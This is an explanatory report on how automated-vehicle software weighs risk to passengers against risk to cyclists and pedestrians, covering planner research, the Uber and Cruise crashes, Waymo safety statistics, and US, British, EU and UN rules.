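Under a selfish rule, which counts only the passenger's risk, the vehicle takes the near pass. It takes the wide pass if the rule is to minimise either the total risk or the largest risk to any individual. Compared with the wide pass, the near pass transfers risk to the cyclist, lowering the passenger's risk by 3 and raising the cyclist's by 15. To justify it, the maker would have to weight the passenger's risk more than five times as heavily as the cyclist's.

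The difference in risk would be too small to notice on a single trip. But if a fleet made ten million such passes a year, the near pass would kill about 20 cyclists and 1 passenger annually, and the wide pass would kill about 5 cyclists and 4 passengers.

The people in the van matter too. Suppose each of them faces a risk of 1 in the near pass and 4 in the wide pass. With five people in the van, the total is 26 for the near pass and 29 for the wide one, so minimising the total now favours the near pass. Minimising the largest individual risk still favours the wide pass, because the near pass leaves the cyclist with a risk of 20. In this case, a maker must choose between fewer expected deaths and a fairer division of risk.

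Often the car can do better by staying behind the cyclist until the van has gone by. Suppose this takes ten seconds and reduces the cyclist's and the passenger's risks to 1 ten-millionth each. Their total risk is then 7 ten-millionths lower than with the wide pass. Goodall cites the $9.4 million that the US Transportation Department then recommended spending to prevent a death, which makes the reduction worth about $6.60. The department valued the passenger's time at $13.30 an hour, so the delay costs about 4 cents. The invented risks are probably far too high for an ordinary pass, but waiting would be worthwhile for these two people even if the risks were a hundred times lower. It could stop being worthwhile if it also delayed a long queue of cars behind.

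### A planner that weighs everyone's risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built software that makes such comparisons continually. At each step, it generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk each path creates for every road user it has detected. It then follows the path that scores best on risk, progress and comfort combined.

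The planner calculates risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury. The researchers estimated it from NHTSA crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users:

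harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants fitted to the crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Δv is the road user's change in speed, which depends on the masses and speeds of both parties and the angle of the collision. A car barely slows when it hits a pedestrian, so the planner calculates far more harm to the pedestrian than to the passengers. It does not account for age, sex or property damage.

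Three principles determine how the planner compares the risks of different paths:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk. In the cyclist example, leaving out the van, the average is 10.5 for the near pass and 4.5 for the wide one.
- The equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks. The difference is 19 for the near pass and 1 for the wide one.
- The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.

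None of these principles is adequate alone. A path that gave both the cyclist and the passenger a risk of 12 would be equal, but worse for both than the wide pass. The planner's maximin principle ignores probability, so it isn't the same as minimising the largest individual risk. If hitting the cyclist and hitting the van would be equally deadly, a path with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash scores the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance. The planner therefore weights the three costs and adds them together.

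It also has a maximum acceptable risk. It can choose a path above this limit only if no path below it is available. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with a car that stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would be too dangerous. They did not propose a value for the limit and thought society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

The most contentious part of the design is a responsibility principle, which gives less weight to risks to people who help to cause the danger. It assigns some responsibility to every motor vehicle because of its mass, which favours pedestrians and cyclists. But it also counts against anyone who breaks a traffic rule, including a pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place. The researchers hoped this would discourage people from stepping out in front of cars they expect to stop.

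That argument resembles the case for the jaywalking laws, and it has similar weaknesses. A child who runs after a ball does not know how the car's software assigns responsibility. An adult who knows that cars can kill already has a much stronger reason to be careful. The researchers acknowledge that software can't always tell carelessness from necessity, as when a pedestrian is running from an attacker. Their planner always gives some weight to each person's risk.

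Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some from recordings of real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which accounted only for the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not calculate risk. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for all groups. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to vulnerable road users were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, and those to the car were only slightly higher.

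The simulated collisions give weaker support, because total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of collisions. The lower risk estimates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the ethical planner chose paths to reduce those same estimates. The researchers gave every principle equal weight in the tests and left out responsibility, since the simulated road users did not react to the car. The tests show that a planner can protect others while adding little risk for its passengers, but not how many injuries it would prevent on real roads.

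### Risk from the other person's viewpoint

A manoeuvre that an automated car calculates to be safe can still endanger someone who doesn't see it coming. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) give the example of an automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind zone and cuts in ahead. The car's planner has its intended path, but the other driver may not know the car is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore argue that a planner should estimate the risk from each road user's viewpoint, including how well that person can predict what the car will do.

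The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has been criticised for ignoring differences in what road users know and in how badly a collision would hurt them. The criticism is right about knowledge but not about injury, because the planner's harm formula gives a higher harm value to a road user who is lighter or unprotected.

Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three ways for a car to plan its path. An egoistic planner considered risk only from the car's viewpoint, an altruistic one considered it only from the viewpoints of others, and a collective one averaged the two. The researchers tested the planners in 683 scenarios involving a T-junction, merging traffic or a motorway. They repeated the tests of the altruistic and collective planners with low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty about what the automated car would do.

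Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The average distance travelled stayed within 2% of the egoistic result in all three settings, so passengers lost little time. The altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

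The collective planner also took account of how well others could predict its movements. It merged into a narrow gap when they could predict them well, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they couldn't. This is sensible if the car estimates other people's awareness correctly. But if it treats someone as aware of it when they aren't, it will drive more assertively when it should be cautious.

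The researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other people predict an automated car's behavior are still at an early stage. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted. The percentages therefore describe simulated risk, mostly between vehicles, and may not apply to a pedestrian looking at a phone.

### Learning how to divide risk

Some developers train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which the software learns from rewards and penalties over many attempts. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car this way, using traffic that the automated-vehicle company Waymo had recorded in six American cities. They used the risk formula of Geisslinger and colleagues and penalized the software for either "ethical" risk, which includes everyone's risk, or "selfish" risk, which includes only the car's. Dangerous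 moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training repeated them more often. Li and Okhrin report that their method reduced ethical risk more than the alternatives they tested, and that the car still drove well.

Even the rewards for ordinary driving can affect how such a system divides risk. The software gained 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for driving off the road. These points don't mean that the finished system treats hitting a pedestrian and driving off the road as equally bad, because the separate risk cost also discourages collisions. But a designer who sets them can be making a moral choice, even though they look like technical parameters.

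Goodall favoured explicit risk calculations partly because investigators could trace them after a crash and adjust them. That is harder with a learned system, because its designers set the penalties used in training but don't directly choose how the car drives. A regulator could still measure the driving, for example by recording how much room the car leaves a cyclist when a van is oncoming and when there is none.

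The simulation also gave the software an unrealistic advantage with vulnerable road users. It supplied accurate information about everyone nearby, and it predicted pedestrians' and cyclists' movements by adding random errors to their actual future paths. On a real street, a car has to detect these people and predict their movements itself. If its sensors miss a pedestrian, the planner cannot calculate the risk to that person, however much weight its designers give to people outside the car.

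## What automated-vehicle rules require for people outside the vehicle, 2018 to 2026

Automated vehicles have driven on American streets for years, and no federal standard governs how their software divides risk between passengers and other people. Two crashes, in Arizona in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, showed how much the companies operating these vehicles could decide for themselves.

### Emergency braking in Tempe

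On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo SUV running an automated driving system that Uber was still developing, with an employee at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

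The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. The software assumed that pedestrians would follow the rule against jaywalking, which motoring clubs had promoted in the 1920s. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

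The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking, to verify the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her during that second. Uber had also capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, although the car could have managed about 0.92 g on that road. If braking within the cap could not prevent a collision, the software only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

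If the car had braked at 0.71 g as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph (28 km/h), ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

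Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. According to Fortune (2018), it disabled Volvo's system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Carmakers later objected to the federal braking rule on similar grounds. But Uber's solution increased the danger to anyone in front of the car and relied on one operator's attention to protect them. The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It said that Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk contributed. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

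### What Cruise left out of its reports

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) underneath the car. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the dragging probably injured her further. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor crash because it protects people from a second one, but the software didn't recognise that someone was under the car.

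Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month and accused it of withholding the dragging from state officials too. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a failing internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case, it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December.

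### Injuries in crashes with Waymo's cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American driverless fleet and is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. Waymo reports that its cars travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

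| Crashes in which anyone was hurt | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The results for pedestrians and cyclists are based on few crashes, but the differences are too large to be chance. Allowing only for random variation in Waymo's counts, the reduction is between about 84% and 97% for pedestrians and between about 74% and 94% for cyclists. Waymo raised the figures for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reductions would still be about 89% for pedestrians and 80% for cyclists.

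Waymo has no equivalent figure for its own passengers, because federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt at each level. Airbag deployments are a rough substitute. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95% less common than in human-driven cars. Subtracting these from all crashes with an airbag deployment leaves those in which only another vehicle's airbag went off, about 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of about 56%. Passengers therefore appear to gain more than people in other vehicles, but both gain, so these figures show no risk transfer. The comparison probably overstates the passengers' advantage, because a car's front airbags usually don't deploy when another vehicle hits it from behind, and rear-end collisions are Waymo's most common injury crashes.

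Waymo produced these figures, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers. An earlier Waymo paper covering 56.7 million miles found no crash type in which its cars did significantly worse than human drivers. The human comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo's insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re also used a stricter benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in that study, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles.

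Teoh and his colleagues at IIHS independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts that human drivers would ignore, so the researchers read each account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

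The IIHS method is less reliable for pedestrian crashes than for crashes in general. Across all companies, the researchers judged that only 15% of the reported pedestrian crashes would have reached the police, and they usually excluded cases where the person complained of pain but left the scene. Judging a few crashes differently could therefore change a pedestrian rate considerably.

Driverless cars that avoid pedestrians by braking abruptly might be hit from behind more often, and the rear-end results test for this transfer of danger. Human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended one another, and Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

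Many driverless cars are empty between trips, which complicates comparisons of injury rates with human-driven cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal reports from several operators and found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with automated cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only automated cars with people in them raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Comparisons of pedestrian and cyclist injuries don't need this correction, because an empty car can still injure people outside it.

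None of these studies can show whether driverless cars kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, and 7,080 pedestrians died in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would kill about 0.6 pedestrians in 271 million miles, though the figure is probably higher on the city streets that Waymo uses. Compared with the national rate, a fleet that killed no pedestrians would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles before chance became an unlikely explanation. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The results may not apply to the fast, unlit roads where many American pedestrians die.

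### School buses, children and ambulances

Injury rates can also miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. By early December, the Austin school district had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 19 times that school year. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that month, but the district reported more illegal passes after the company had updated its fleet. Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes have not always solved the company's problems.

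In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and estimated with a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The estimate is plausible because the software reacts faster than a person, but it covers only what happened after the child appeared. Under the approach the European expert group recommended in 2020, investigators would also ask whether 17 mph was too fast beside double-parked cars as children arrived at school.

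The same question may go unanswered when a car doesn't make contact. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a father's account of a Waymo that stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter after she fell in a San Francisco crosswalk. Waymo says the car wouldn't have hit her.

However, a driverless car can be involved in a crash that it didn't cause. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, whose two riders also reported injuries. In Miami Beach the same month, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to the company's account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in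 a crash*. NHTSA received reports of both crashes, even though other cars hit the pedestrian and the cyclist.

Crash data also leave out people harmed when a driverless car blocks an ambulance or a fire engine. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Transportation Department urged developers to fix the problem, calling a vehicle that cannot deal safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public".

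### American rules for automated vehicles

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under a Standing General Order. The order originally ranked any crash involving a vulnerable road user among the most important to report, along with crashes involving deaths, hospital treatment, airbag deployments or towed vehicles. In June 2025, the agency raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, bringing it closer to what the police require of human drivers. The order provides a record of harm to people outside the vehicle and gave NHTSA grounds to penalise Cruise, but it doesn't set a standard for how safely a car must drive near those people.

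The federal standards for new vehicles were mostly written for vehicles with human drivers and occupants, and NHTSA has been revising them to cover vehicles without either. In March 2022, it exempted vehicles designed to carry only goods from several standards that protect occupants. This makes sense because an airbag is useless in a vehicle with no seats. But fronts that crumple also protect people in other cars, and manufacturers build them largely to pass occupant-protection tests. A delivery vehicle that no longer has to pass those tests could have a very stiff front, and the 2022 rule didn't limit how dangerous exempted vehicles can be to the people they hit.

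Nuro, a Californian company, had already shown that removing the occupants could make a vehicle less dangerous to people outside it. Its R2 delivery vehicle had a top speed of 25 mph and carried only goods. In February 2020, NHTSA exempted it from rules requiring side mirrors, a windshield and a rear-view display that switches off when the vehicle moves forward. Nuro rounded the corners where the mirrors would have been and replaced the windshield with a panel that absorbed energy if it hit a pedestrian. It later announced a model with an external airbag, but delayed production and in 2024 turned to licensing its software. The exemption limited how many vehicles Nuro could make and required it to report on their operation, but did not require the soft front. Nuro chose that itself, and a company with a rigid steel vehicle could have applied for a similar exemption.

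NHTSA began another change in June 2026. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency plans to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to meet the existing stopping distances, under a different test procedure. The stopping-distance requirement matters to pedestrians, but it ensures only that a vehicle can stop when its software applies the brakes. In the Tempe crash, Uber's Volvo had good brakes, but the software did not apply them. NHTSA says it is separately developing requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real traffic. Until it finishes, it relies mainly on its power to investigate and recall unsafe software after a problem appears.

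The pedestrian-braking standard is the closest thing to a federal performance rule for protecting people outside the vehicle. It covers light vehicles in general, and NHTSA has proposed postponing its 2029 deadline. The standard would test whether a vehicle stops for a pedestrian, but not how fast it drives past a school.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, pending in Congress, would require developers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. It would also let each company sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year under an exemption, up from 2,500. A safety case could include separate evidence on pedestrians and cyclists, but a general requirement to show that risk is reasonable would not make a company show how it divides that risk between occupants and other road users.

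### British, European and United Nations rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles and judge vehicles against them. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The first aim is stricter than matching the average for all drivers, including drunk ones, so Waymo's published figures would not be enough to show that a vehicle meets it. Ministers must consult groups that represent road users when writing the principles, and must monitor how well vehicles in use meet them.

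Neither aim requires separate results for people inside and outside the vehicle, though ministers could add such a requirement through the principles. Under the Act, a company can also commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information, the kind of conduct seen at Cruise. The offence is more serious if the vehicle later kills or seriously injures someone. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

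The European Union has the most explicit rule on dividing risk. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires that protecting people outside the vehicle not rank below protecting those inside. When there is a risk of collision, the software should account for how vulnerable each road user is, and it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. A car that followed von Hugo's 2016 remark about saving the person inside would break EU law. But the regulation mainly covers emergencies and doesn't set a maximum risk for cyclists during ordinary overtaking. Approval was also initially limited to small production runs.

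The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, includes a test in which the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h. It includes this test even though it allows the system only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it forward for adoption in June. Manufacturers would have to submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles in use, and the system would have to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. That standard protects everyone in principle, but it sets no separate limit for any group.

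### How an average can hide a transfer

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 80 in their own vehicles and 20 outside them. Three companies offer to replace those drivers, and each would reduce total deaths to 60.

| Who drives | Deaths inside | Deaths outside | Total | Share outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Company A | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
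| Company B | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Company C | 48 | 12 | 60 | 20% |

All three companies could truthfully advertise 40% fewer deaths. Company A's cars transfer risk, because deaths inside fall by 50 and deaths outside rise by 10. Company B's provide an unequal benefit, and Company C's reduce both risks in the same proportion. A regulator who sees only the total can't tell the companies apart. The share of deaths outside rises with both Company A and Company B, so a rise in that share doesn't distinguish those two.

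Company A saves 40 lives, as many as the others, and refusing it would mean losing those lives if it were the only company available. But the ten extra people who die outside its cars each year gain nothing from the protection inside, and Company B saves as many lives without those extra deaths. The regulator would also need about two years of data to detect the transfer, because a rise from 20 to 30 deaths after one year could be due to chance.

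American exemption law uses an average of this kind. A manufacturer can seek an exemption by showing that its vehicle's "overall safety level" at least equals that of vehicles that meet every standard. Company A could argue that its cars qualify.

### Separate limits, open data, liability and softer fronts

The most direct remedy is to require a fleet to do no worse than human drivers for each group separately, including its own occupants, people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. That would stop Company A but allow Company B. To rule out unequal benefits as well, a regulator could require a minimum improvement for every group. Waymo's results for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that a well-run fleet could meet a fairly demanding minimum.

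A limit on deaths would take too long to enforce, but a limit on injuries is practical. In Waymo's human benchmark, drivers have an injury crash with a pedestrian about once every 3 million miles and with a cyclist about once every 4 million. A fleet with no such crashes would need to drive about 9 million miles to show that it was probably safer than human drivers for pedestrians, and about 12.5 million for cyclists. Waymo passed both distances long ago. A new company could not drive that far before it started operating, so regulators would have to rely on track tests and simulation at first and limit the size of its fleet until it had enough miles.

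Even with per-mile limits, total crashes could rise, because cheap robotaxis could increase the amount of driving. Waymo replies that overall travel would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its safety benefit, but this understates the growth needed. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced to be in as many. For a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers, a small increase in travel could cancel the benefit.

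None of these limits would work without better data. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. NHTSA could require companies to report mileage by city and road type. It could also require them to list everyone hurt in each crash, with their injuries and whether they were in the automated vehicle, in another vehicle or on foot. If the reports also recorded whether the car was empty, researchers would not have to infer this from passengers' seat belt use, as Jang did.

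Regulators should also depend less on the companies' own descriptions of crashes. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had hit the other, based on the written accounts. Separate data on the points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Almost half of the reports that named a police agency elsewhere on the form did not mention the police in the written account. Some omissions are probably innocent, and companies have good reasons to keep passengers' locations private. An independent agency could still hold the sensor recordings of every crash that injures someone. Access to those recordings would have exposed the dragging in San Francisco at once.

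Liability could make companies pay for the risks they shift to others. The owner of a heavy pickup pays little for the extra danger, but a robotaxi operator has the money to pay large damages, is involved in every crash its cars have, and can change how the whole fleet drives. In the earlier example of a car overtaking a cyclist, an operator that paid the full cost of every death would choose the wide pass. The near pass would save it money only if cyclists' families recovered less than a fifth of their losses.

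Families may recover that little if they have to prove a defect in software that only the company understands, or if a court blames the cyclist. Britain partly removed this obstacle with a 2018 law that requires the insurer to pay when an automated vehicle causes an injury while driving itself. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer. Victims who were careless still receive less, so the jaywalking problem remains. Liability also doesn't cover near misses, or cases where a vehicle blocks an ambulance and the patient cannot prove that the delay mattered.

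The shape of a driverless vehicle matters however well it drives, because even the safest fleet still hits people. NHTSA's proposed hood standard would not be enough for these vehicles, because some of them, including Zoox's, are boxes with no conventional hood. A hood test would not cover the flat panel that would hit a pedestrian. A better standard would test whatever part of the vehicle would strike a child's or an adult's head, chest and legs.

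Vehicles that carry only goods are the easiest case for such a rule. They don't need a strong cabin or thick pillars, so designers can use the space for a deep, soft front, as Nuro did. NHTSA could make such a front a condition of the 2022 exemption from occupant standards. It could also apply the same reasoning to robotaxi software. When a robotaxi is empty, its software should allow damage to the car whenever that reduces the danger to someone else.
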